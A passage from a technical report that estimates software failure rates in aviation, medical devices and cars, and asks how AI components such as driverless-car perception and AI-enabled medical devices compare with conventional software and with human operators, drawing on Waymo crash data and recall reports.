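For example, if programmers introduce 20 coding faults, a review catches half and testing catches 80% of the rest, then two remain. The researchers fitted the model to one project at a company that made safety-critical systems, then used it to predict how many faults remained in another. The median prediction was about four, with a 50% chance of between two and seven, and users had found five. The model also predicted that most of the remaining faults would be in the requirements, because the checks on requirements were about a tenth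 as effective as those on design and code.

Bloomfield and Guerra combine such an estimate with an earlier theory that turns a number of faults into a bound on the failure rate. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ, and engineers remove it the first time it does. The chance that it is still present after T hours is e^(−λT), so it adds λe^(−λT) to the expected failure rate. This is largest when λ = 1/T. A fault with a higher rate would probably have shown itself already, and one with a lower rate does less harm. For N faults, therefore:

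expected failure rate ≤ N / (e × T), where e ≈ 2.72

With four remaining faults, the bound falls to 10⁻⁹ per hour only after about 1.5 billion hours of operation, and even with one fault it takes 370 million hours. A low fault density therefore cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour before the software enters service, though it is good evidence of careful work. Ladkin advises giving up such claims.

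### Whether anyone has tested the standards

In 2014, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, organised a workshop on how to find out whether software safety standards work. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, their account of the workshop, reports little compelling evidence either way. They do not accept aviation's good record as proof that its standard works, because the same careful, experienced companies might have built safe software without it. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would have.

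A standard could work in several ways, which is part of the difficulty. It could catch faults, teach developers good habits, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give certifiers the power to insist on a safer design. If it works mainly by keeping incompetent companies out, Level A and Level B software might be equally good even though the standard is worth having, so German's result would not be an argument against it.

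At the workshop, the safety researcher John McDermid proposed testing the levels directly by checking whether dangerous faults are rarer in software developed to higher ones. Companies have the data but fear that sharing it would help their competitors or the lawyers suing them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect the records and remove the names. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), a short paper by assessors at the research institute ISTI, concludes that conforming to a standard does not by itself make a product fit for safe use, partly because researchers have studied the link between process and product too little.

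Techniques are easier to test than whole standards. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University with 48 errors planted in the requirements and designs of car software. Human review and two software tools each found all 48. The tool from Tudor's own company also found an error that nobody had planted, and it worked 60–80% faster. These results are a reason to use the tool, but the trial did not measure failures on the road.

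The answers for the three industries are therefore:

| Industry | Did accidents stay within the target? | Did the software itself fail that rarely? | Did higher levels produce better software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes for the average condition; no for the original MCAS; cannot be known for most single functions | Cannot be known; MCAS did not | Cannot be known for service; static analysis found no difference between Levels A and B |
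| Medical devices | No target exists | No target exists; defibrillators would meet a borrowed one, if the records are complete | Cannot be known; recall records omit the safety class |
| Cars | No target exists for software; cannot be known against the borrowed 10⁻⁸ | Cannot be known, for the same reason | Cannot be known; recall notices omit the ASIL |

### Deriving Bishop's bound on accidents

Bishop attributes much of airliners' good record to mitigation and repair, and his bound on accidents takes only a few steps to derive.

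Take a single dangerous fault. After each failure, engineers diagnose and correctly repair it with probability p_fix, which stays the same however many failures came before. The chance that the fault causes exactly n failures is the chance of n − 1 unsuccessful attempts followed by a success. Averaging over all values of n gives

expected failures = Σ n × p_fix × (1 − p_fix)^(n−1) = 1 / p_fix

With N dangerous faults, the total is at most N / p_fix. If each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc, then

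expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

This formula includes neither the failure rate nor the size of the fleet. A fault that causes frequent failures reaches the same expected total as a rarer one, only sooner. This holds only if the fleet stops flying during each repair.

Bishop's example is an avionics unit with one dangerous fault, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, p_fix = 0.1 and p_acc = 0.001. The manufacturer sells ten units a month, and each runs 60% of the time. A month has about 730 hours, so in t months the fleet accumulates about 2,190t² hours of operation (10 × 0.6 × 730 × t²/2).

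1. The fault causes ten failures on average before a successful repair. At 10⁻⁴ per hour, these take 100,000 hours, which the fleet reaches after 6.8 months.
2. The repair takes another three months. By then, the fleet has run for about 210,000 hours and had 21 failures.
3. One failure in 1,000 causes an accident, so the expected number of accidents is 0.021. The chance that the fault never causes one is about 98%.
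4. Bishop divides 0.021 by 16 million hours, his figure for five years of sales, and gets 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

Without repairs, the rate would stay at 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The last step seems to contain an arithmetic error. Bishop's formula gives 2,190 × 60² = 7.9 million hours for five years, half the number he uses, which makes the accident rate about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Repairs still reduce the rate nearly fortyfold, but the result is no longer so close to 10⁻⁹. The rate would fall below 10⁻⁹ if sales continued for ten years, because the fleet would log four times as many hours and the fault would already have been fixed.

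In the model, the initial failure rate has relatively little effect on the average accident rate. In Bishop's figures, software that starts out ten times less reliable has an average accident rate less than three times higher. A manufacturer can gain as much by making failures easier to diagnose, for example by recording more data in flight, as by removing the same proportion of faults before release.

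### Testing the assumptions

The average does not show that the risk from the fault falls entirely on early users. Until engineers remove the fault, everyone who flies with the unit faces an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the target. In the example, this period lasts about ten months and accounts for less than 3% of the fleet's hours over five years, but all of the expected accidents. Bishop acknowledges the extra danger to early users and says that regulators do not accept this kind of argument. He suggests that a manufacturer could limit the fleet's growth during a trial period, so that fewer people are exposed before the repair.

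The assumed value of p_acc can be far too low. For MCAS, the actual value was about two-thirds. With that value and the others unchanged, the formula gives 6.7 expected accidents instead of 0.01, though regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two accidents.

Bishop's explanation fits airliners much better than cars. The value of p_fix depends on people noticing and reporting failures, which aviation is unusually good at. If drivers recognise only one airbag failure in ten, p_fix is a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and the expected number of accidents is ten times higher. The model also assumes that a repair reaches every unit, which was nearly true of the A320's software but not of GM's airbags.

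The model excludes new faults introduced by repairs, unless they are in the same piece of code. If each successful repair adds a new dangerous fault with probability q, the total number of faults rises from N to N / (1 − q). At q = 0.2, this means only a quarter more accidents. In the FDA's data from the 1990s, however, changes made after release had introduced 79% of the faults behind software recalls. This suggests that q may not be small, although the 79% is a share of faults, not the probability that a repair adds one.

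Assuming a single dangerous fault is also optimistic for a large program. If 1% of anomalies are dangerous and SPARK's average of four anomalies per thousand lines applies, a program of 100,000 lines has four dangerous faults, and the bound is four times as high.

### Software with no dangerous faults

The rival explanation for the good record is that most critical aircraft software contains no dangerous faults, so there is nothing to mitigate or repair. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect in Rushby's sense, but an assessor can give a probability that it is.

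That probability leads to a failure probability in a few steps. For a single demand on the software,

P(failure) = P(failure, if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure, if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software does not fail, so only the second term remains. Nuclear regulators, for example, typically want tests to show a failure probability below 10⁻³. If they accepted a 90% probability that the software was perfect, testing would only have to show a probability below 10⁻², which takes a tenth as many tests.

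Service without failures also raises the probability of perfection. Suppose an assessor is initially 90% confident that a program is perfect and believes that, if imperfect, it would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. An imperfect program would then have only a 0.7% chance of surviving 50,000 hours. If the program does survive, the probability that it is imperfect falls from 10% to about 0.07%, and its expected failure rate is then about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is far lower than the rate an assessor with no prior knowledge could claim from the same test. But the improvement depends on the assumed failure rate. If an imperfect program would fail only once in ten million hours, surviving 50,000 hours barely changes the probability that the program is perfect.

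Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail. On that assumption, Level A software can achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ only if its chance of being imperfect is also about 10⁻⁹, and Rushby doubts that the chance is so low. He thinks it plausible that the extensive testing of complete aircraft keeps the failure probability of imperfect software down to 10⁻³. Dividing his estimate of the overall failure rate, 10⁻⁷, by this probability gives a chance of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴.

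Even a 10⁻⁴ chance of imperfection now looks optimistic. As a rough guess, suppose airlines have flown 20 aircraft types developed under DO-178B, each with 100 critical functions. If the program for each function had a 10⁻⁴ chance of being imperfect, we would expect 0.2 imperfect programs among the 2,000. At least three have been found: MCAS, the 787's generator controls and version L104 of the A320's elevator software. That makes the chance of imperfection at least 1.5 × 10⁻³, counting only known faults.

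The record suggests that both explanations are partly right. Most critical functions have no known dangerous failure, as one would expect if most of the programs were perfect or very nearly so. Where dangerous failures did occur, crews, backups and repairs usually prevented a disaster. An assessor can also combine the two arguments. If there is a 90% chance that a program has no dangerous fault, and otherwise a 2% chance of an accident over the fleet's life, the overall chance of an accident is 0.2%. Bishop recommends using his model this way, to support a claim of zero faults in case that claim is wrong.

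### Separately written versions

Designers can also try to protect against faults by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one demand in 10,000, and they fail independently, the majority will be wrong on only about three demands in 100 million.

Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities worked from the same specification, without talking to one another, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran each one on a million random inputs. The programs were individually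 very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Much of the overlap came from a few difficult geometry problems.

Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. They also said that claims of ultra-high reliability from separate versions remained unproven, and that relying on those claims where lives were at risk raised ethical questions. In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton used the same data to calculate that three voting versions would fail five to nine times less often than one, which could still make the method worth paying for. According to Daniels and Tudor, Littlewood and two colleagues replied that nobody could be sure of such a gain without measuring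 how strongly the versions' failures were related.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write programs. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs; if they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many had the same bug, drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

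Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. The others averaged about 173, so voting mainly protected against picking the worst program. Voting could not help when two programs in a group shared the mistake about circles.

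Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar result on 224 programming problems. Using groups of five versions raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of that expected under independence.

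Bishop assumes that using different versions of a program reduces dangerous failures by at most a factor of 100, and these results suggest that even this is optimistic when the versions are written from one specification. Testing cannot establish a much larger gain either. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that versions fail independently at the low failure rates life-critical systems need. An experimenter would have to observe how rarely the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

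A simple monitor that shuts off the main program when it breaches a safety rule is a better-founded kind of redundancy. Rushby explains that whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on which inputs make the main program fail, so an assessor can multiply the main program's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the main program fails dangerously at 10⁻⁴ per hour and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the combined rate of dangerous failure is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The designer must also make sure that the monitor rarely shuts off a program that is working properly.

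Regulators disagree about separate versions of software. EASA has told manufacturers that careful development alone is not enough protection against a common error that disables all flight controls. It asks for independence but does not strictly require different software. Daniels and Tudor report that the FAA took a different view, and that EASA based its position on a draft it never formally issued. They also point out that separate teams offer no protection when their shared requirements are wrong. Two teams given Boeing's original requirements for MCAS would both have written software that relied on one sensor.

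## Measuring AI components in the same roles

Engineers train an AI component on data instead of writing out its behaviour as rules. Its developers usually report its accuracy, such as the share of test images it classifies correctly. To compare the component with the record of conventional software, an analyst has to convert that accuracy into dangerous failures per hour or per demand. Two components with the same accuracy can have dangerous failure rates that differ by a factor of billions, depending on how long each error lasts.

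### From errors per image to failures per hour

Take a car's camera system that checks for pedestrians ten times a second and misreads one frame in a thousand:

- 10 frames a second × 3,600 seconds = 36,000 frames an hour.
- 36,000 × 0.001 = 36 errors an hour.

At ten images a second, a classifier with 99.9% accuracy therefore makes an error every 100 seconds. Lohn calculated that it would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to make only one error in a thousand hours. To meet the ASIL D hardware limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, it could misread no more than about three images in ten trillion.

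No camera system comes close to that, but it doesn't have to, because most misread frames are harmless. The rate that matters for safety is

dangerous failures per hour = errors per hour × P(error lasts long enough to matter) × P(someone is in danger at the time) × P(no backup intervenes)

Each probability applies to the errors that remain after the previous step. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, work in the opposite direction, deriving a requirement for the learned component from a safety target for the whole system. They list the system's hazards, draw a fault tree of the combinations of failures that could cause each one, and divide the target among the components. For a classifier, this gives a maximum probability of misclassifying a random input.

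### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Cars usually rely on a tracker that follows each object over time and fills in short gaps, so a pedestrian the detector misses in one frame stays on the car's internal map. Suppose the tracker loses someone only when the detector misses them in five consecutive frames, or half a second. If the misses were independent, five in a row would almost never happen.

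But the cause of a miss, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. The table shows how the 36 errors an hour change as that persistence rises. The average error rate is one frame in a thousand in every row.

| Chance that a miss continues into the next frame | Separate runs of misses per hour | Runs of five frames or more per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 36 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
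| 0.1 | 32 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Accuracy alone is therefore almost useless for predicting how often the tracker will lose someone. A developer who reports accuracy should also report how long the errors last.

Voting has the same weakness. If three detectors each misread one frame in a thousand, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about three frames in a million, or once every nine hours. If a tenth of each detector's errors are common to all three, perhaps because they learned from similar images, those shared errors alone make the majority wrong 3.6 times an hour. Separately written conventional programs also share mistakes, but detectors trained on the same data have an additional reason to fail together.

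The bottom row has 2.4 long misses an hour. If the person is in the car's path in one of every 10,000 of these misses, and a separate radar braking system catches 99 of every 100 such cases, there are 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. These inputs are invented, and the radar's catch rate is the easiest to get wrong. If heavy rain that blinds the camera also makes the radar miss half of the cases, the rate of dangerous failures in those conditions is fifty times higher.

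Filtering also slows the car's reaction. A tracker that waits five frames before treating a new object as real adds a delay of half a second, and at 40 mph the car travels 29 feet in that time.

### Why test accuracy may not hold in use

The calculation started from an error rate of one frame in a thousand, which a developer would normally measure on images held back from training. That number depends on the mix of images:

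overall error rate = sum over all conditions of (share of inputs × error rate in that condition)

If the detector misreads 0.05% of frames in good conditions and 5% in heavy rain at night, a test set with 1% rainy night images gives almost exactly one error per thousand frames. In a place where a tenth of the driving happens on rainy nights, the same detector makes 196 errors an hour instead of the 36 expected from the test set. Dong's team therefore weights each region of possible inputs by how often it will occur in use. They also test whether the classification stays the same after small changes to an input, because learned classifiers are known for failing that test.

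In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) doubt that anyone can build a representative test set for most visual tasks. Dataset builders usually choose some categories and then fill them with pictures from search engines or their own cameras. Pollsters call this quota sampling, and its results can be far off even when every quota is full. Confidence intervals depend on random sampling, so they mean little here, and collecting more images the same way does not help. Well-known image classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers built by the same procedure as the originals.

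They conclude that using held-back test sets has little statistical foundation, and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions. That conclusion is too strong for many components. As they acknowledge, all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, as long as its work does not change much. A fleet of cars can also record a random sample of what its cameras see. Someone still has to establish the right answer for each image, which is expensive, but the sample comes from actual use.

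Lohn's experiments offer some reassurance about unfamiliar inputs. The performance of the image models he tested declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, and sometimes no faster than people's did.

### The crash record of driverless cars

Crash records don't need the conversion, because they measure the complete car with its trackers and backups. The most detailed public record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

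The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The 95% intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 95% (85–99%) |
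| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 82% (79–85%) |

If the cars averaged 15 mph, a guess for city traffic that includes time at red lights, they ran for about 18 million hours. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or death would then be 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with a 95% upper bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the rate of crashes with any injury would be 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

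Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, so none of these figures is a software failure rate. Almost half of the injury crashes (88 of 183) were rear-end collisions, and the reduction for these was only 48%. Crashes that involve no other road user are a closer measure of the car's own mistakes. Waymo had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, compared with 72 expected. But crash data leave out dangerous mistakes that didn't lead to a crash.

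The reductions are too large for chance to explain, so the remaining doubts are about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction is 74% instead of 82%. The reduction for serious injuries is large without such a correction, but it is based on only three crashes. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time, and two more crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

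The human rate also varies a great deal by city. By this measure, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), mostly because the human rate is higher there. Waymo's adjustment does not account for time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

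Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, and the crash reports it uses are public because federal rules require them. One of the earlier papers, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles. That is lower than the current 0.67, but it corresponds to only three crashes and its 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 1.2, so the difference is no reason to think the cars have become worse.

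The airbag figures suggest the opposite. Waymo's explanation of its statistics gives an earlier count of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The other 46 crashes happened in the later miles, at a rate of 0.23 per million. The rate may have halved because the software improved, because the cars drove on different streets, or because Waymo changed which crashes it counts.

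### School buses, floods and closed lanes

Waymo has also recalled its entire driverless fleet several times, in most cases for behaviour that had not caused a collision. The best documented recall, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerns school buses, which drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known problems. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking it.

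Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week that autumn, so the nine weeks after the release reached most of the fleet give a rate:

- Exposure: 9 × 2 million = 18 million miles, or about 1.2 million hours at 15 mph.
- Measured rate: 12 ÷ 1.2 million = 1 × 10⁻⁵ citations per hour.
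- Upper bound at 95%: 19.4 ÷ 1.2 million = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The true rate of illegal passes must be higher, because police do not see them all. As with airbags, a rate per demand (here, per stopped school bus) would be more useful.

The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). Five human drivers also passed the bus. An analyst who multiplies a car's error rate by the chance that its backup fails should also count the times the backup causes the failure, as it did here by turning a safe stop into a violation.

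In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. School officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, most of them after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

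In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after a single event. An empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). As an interim measure, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The restriction lowers the failure rate without improving the software, so hours driven before and after it are not comparable exposure.

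The freeway recalls show how the same error can recur across a fleet. On 11 April 2026, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

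The thirteen events fell on only three days, so they are not thirteen independent failures. Treating them as three clusters of similar size gives an upper bound 2.6 times the measured rate, compared with 1.6 times if they were independent. Lohn points out that differences between human operators give some protection against everyone failing at once. Identical copies of a driving system lack that protection, and a road closure presents each of them with the same problem.

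Waymo updated its fleet in June and resumed freeway trips. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more incidents involving closed lanes, none with a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Days later, it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

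These recalls don't contradict the crash data, because the two measure different parts of safety. Waymo uses human crash rates from surface streets, so its comparison doesn't cover freeways. A car can also break the law near a school bus many times before anyone gets hurt.

### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, most of which analyse medical images. Chen and colleagues found 162 recall entries for 878 of them and compared these with 9,639 entries for software-related devices generally. Software was the official cause of 46% of the AI entries and 39% of the others.

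The gap is suggestive at best. Companies were still investigating the cause for 23% of the AI entries, compared with 6% of the comparison group, and leaving out these entries widens the gap to 60% against 41%. But some recalls account for more than one entry, and the researchers assembled the two groups differently. A device entered the AI group because the FDA had listed it, while many entries in the other group qualified because their text mentioned software.

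AI devices had 0.18 recall entries per device, against 0.26 for conventional devices that reached the market by the same route. Many of the AI devices are new and have had less time to be recalled, so the lower rate doesn't show that they are safer.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the reasons for recalls. Of 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 40 (5.8%) had been recalled by November 2024, with 113 recalls in total. Software issues accounted for 85 of the recalls (75%). A single device was recalled 27 of the 113 times. There were also 489 reports of adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death.

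Most of the faults described could have happened in a device with no AI. Software flipped images left to right, brought up the wrong patient's scan for comparison, lost data, miscalculated a radiation dose or failed to start on time. Other devices had weak batteries, a cracking handle or grease that left marks on head scans. A product whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis sounds the most like an error by a trained model among the examples for the 40 devices.

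One reason is that the model is a small part of most of these products, and the ordinary code around it has many more places where faults can occur. A scanner may be on the FDA's list because one feature uses a trained network, while ordinary code moves the table, loads and rotates the images, matches them to patients and stores the results.

The other reason is that a model's errors seldom look like defects. If a scan appears under the wrong name, somebody can point to it and the company has to act. If a cancer detector with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses a tumour, the miss is consistent with its label, because that sensitivity means missing one tumour in ten. If a change of scanner lowered the sensitivity to 85%, no single missed tumour would reveal it. A hospital would need about 250 patients with confirmed cancer to have a good chance of noticing, and in a screening programme where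 one person in 100 has cancer, that means following about 25,000 people. Recalls therefore undercount errors by the model itself, probably by a lot.

Testing before sale does not supply the missing data. Fewer than half of the devices' public summaries gave a sample size, and the median of those was 300. Even if a device made no errors on 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be one in 100. Only 24% of the summaries reported sensitivity. As with conventional devices, there are no usage figures from which to calculate a failure rate.

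### Learned components in aircraft

There seems to be no public service record from which to calculate the failure rate of a learned component in an airliner. In flight tests that Airbus completed in 2020, an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition. Even after 500 landings without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would still be 0.6% per landing.

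A runway detector's error rate is best converted to errors per landing, because the detector is not used during cruise. If it processes ten frames a second during the last two minutes of an approach, it processes 1,200 frames, and an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 1.2 errors per landing. To keep catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on two-hour flights, the whole landing function may fail only twice in a billion landings. Nearly all of the reduction from the first rate to the second would have to come from filtering, from other instruments such as radio guidance and satellite positioning, and from pilots who can abandon the approach.

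*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a study involving engineers from Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and other companies, sets out the obstacles to certifying such components. It considers only models that finish learning before they enter service, as a reasonable first step. Even for these, it lists the probability of error, the quality of the data and the difficulty of writing a specification among the main unsolved problems. A learned component's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, whereas a conventional program's behaviour comes from its developer's instructions, which a reviewer can read.

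Some networks avoid the specification problem. Researchers at Stanford, for example, trained networks to reproduce a large lookup table that specifies which way a drone should turn when another aircraft comes too close. The table acts as a complete requirement, so a tester can check the network's advice against it for any encounter. A disagreement is an implementation fault in the usual sense. If the advice in the table is bad, that is a requirements fault, and the network will reproduce it.

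### Faults without a complete requirement

For most learned components, nobody can write such a table. There are more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ordinary colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, and Goldman and Tsotsos cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very cautious minimum for the number that a camera could capture. A company can require its cars to stay out of construction zones, but it cannot list every arrangement of cones, signs and barriers that makes a construction zone.

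This blurs the line between implementation faults and requirements faults. The flooded road still looks like a requirements fault, because the car detected the water but responded too weakly. A car that drives between cones because it gives more weight to another hazard also has a requirements fault, since someone could have specified a better priority. But when a car fails to recognise the construction zone at all, there may be no faulty line of code or requirement. The car has still failed in its purpose, and the cause lies in what it learned. An analyst can put such events in a third tally, so that they are counted without inflating either of the other two.

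The effects of changing an AI component are also harder to predict. A programmer who edits one function can usually work out which others depend on it, although this can go wrong too, as it did with the A320's version L104. Retraining adjusts many of a model's internal values at once, so the model can perform better on average but worse in a situation nobody thought to test. Waymo's school bus fault fits this pattern, because a change in how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour broke their handling of school buses. The recall report does not describe the prediction method as learned, but developers of driverless cars commonly use learned models for this task.

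Littlewood's rule of treating repaired software as new is therefore at least as important for AI components, but following it takes a lot of driving. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a new release does better would take about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo's fleet drove roughly four million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so this would take nearly four weeks. Showing that the release is as good as the fleet's overall record of 0.011 per million miles would take about 270 million miles without a serious crash. That is well over a year of driving, whereas the release that fixed the school bus fault came 11 weeks after the one that introduced it.

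## Choosing the baseline and making the comparison

Waymo's driverless taxis have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers in the same areas, but about 10,000 times as many as a standard of one failure in a billion hours would allow.

The verdict on an AI component depends heavily on the baseline. An analyst can compare the component with the written integrity target, the record of conventional software in the same job, the human operator, or the whole system without the component.

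### The written target

The best reason to use a written target is that regulators fixed it before the AI component existed, so the developer cannot adjust it to suit the results. The target also stays the same when a conventional product performs badly.

It is a double standard to require a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from the AI component alone, because no regulator requires this of conventional aircraft software. The maker of a learned component can't use most of the usual argument that the software was developed carefully, because nobody can trace the component's behaviour line by line to written requirements. But a regulator who demanded a measured rate of 10⁻⁹ instead would reject even a component safer than the program it replaced.

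The solution is to apply the target to the complete function and allow the component to fall short of it. If a neural network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the conventional monitor that can shut it off has a one in 100,000 chance of being imperfect, the combined rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is a demanding requirement for the monitor, since known faults in critical aircraft programs suggest a chance of imperfection of at least 1.5 × 10⁻³. At 1.5 × 10⁻³, the combined rate could be as high as 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The target therefore suits functions whose failure would be catastrophic and for which designers can write a monitor much simpler than an ordinary program.

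### The record of conventional software

When an AI component replaces a program, the people who depended on the program lose whatever protection it actually gave them. The old program's record is therefore the most direct baseline, and using it avoids the double standard.

Usually, though, there is no good service record to use as a baseline. Hospitals don't publish how many hours their pumps run, and most aircraft functions have had too few failures to give a useful rate. A product with a poor record is also a weak baseline. An AI component that failed once in a million hours would fail half as often as the original MCAS, but still at 1,000 times the target rate for a catastrophic condition.

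Analysts can avoid setting the baseline too low by pooling data from functions of the same severity instead of using only the product being replaced. Missing data are harder to deal with, so this baseline works best for functions with long records and known exposure, such as the software in implanted defibrillators.

### The human operator

Many AI components replace a person. Lohn notes that regulators certify human operators differently from software, through exams, required hours of supervised experience and continuing checks of fitness for duty. The rest of a critical system also allows for human error. In 2020 Lohn thought licensing AI as an operator was promising but not a near-term solution. Driverless taxis have since made the human driver the usual baseline on the road.

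It is difficult to decide which human drivers to use as the baseline. Suppose that drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause 40% of the serious crashes. Everyone else then causes serious crashes at two-thirds of the average rate per mile (0.6 ÷ 0.9). A self-driving car with a rate 20% below average would make the roads safer if it replaced a random sample of drivers, but a sober, rested and attentive driver who switched to it would have a higher risk of a serious crash.

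The average driver is the right baseline for estimating how self-driving cars affect public safety, as long as the cars replace average drivers. The careful driver is a better baseline for deciding whether to license the cars, because the average includes people who drive drunk, which a driving licence doesn't permit.

Automated cars make mistakes of their own, so the share of crashes that involve human error does not show how many crashes automation would prevent. Advocates of automation often cite this share, which was 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Insurance claims are better evidence. The same document reports a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population.

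### The system with and without the component

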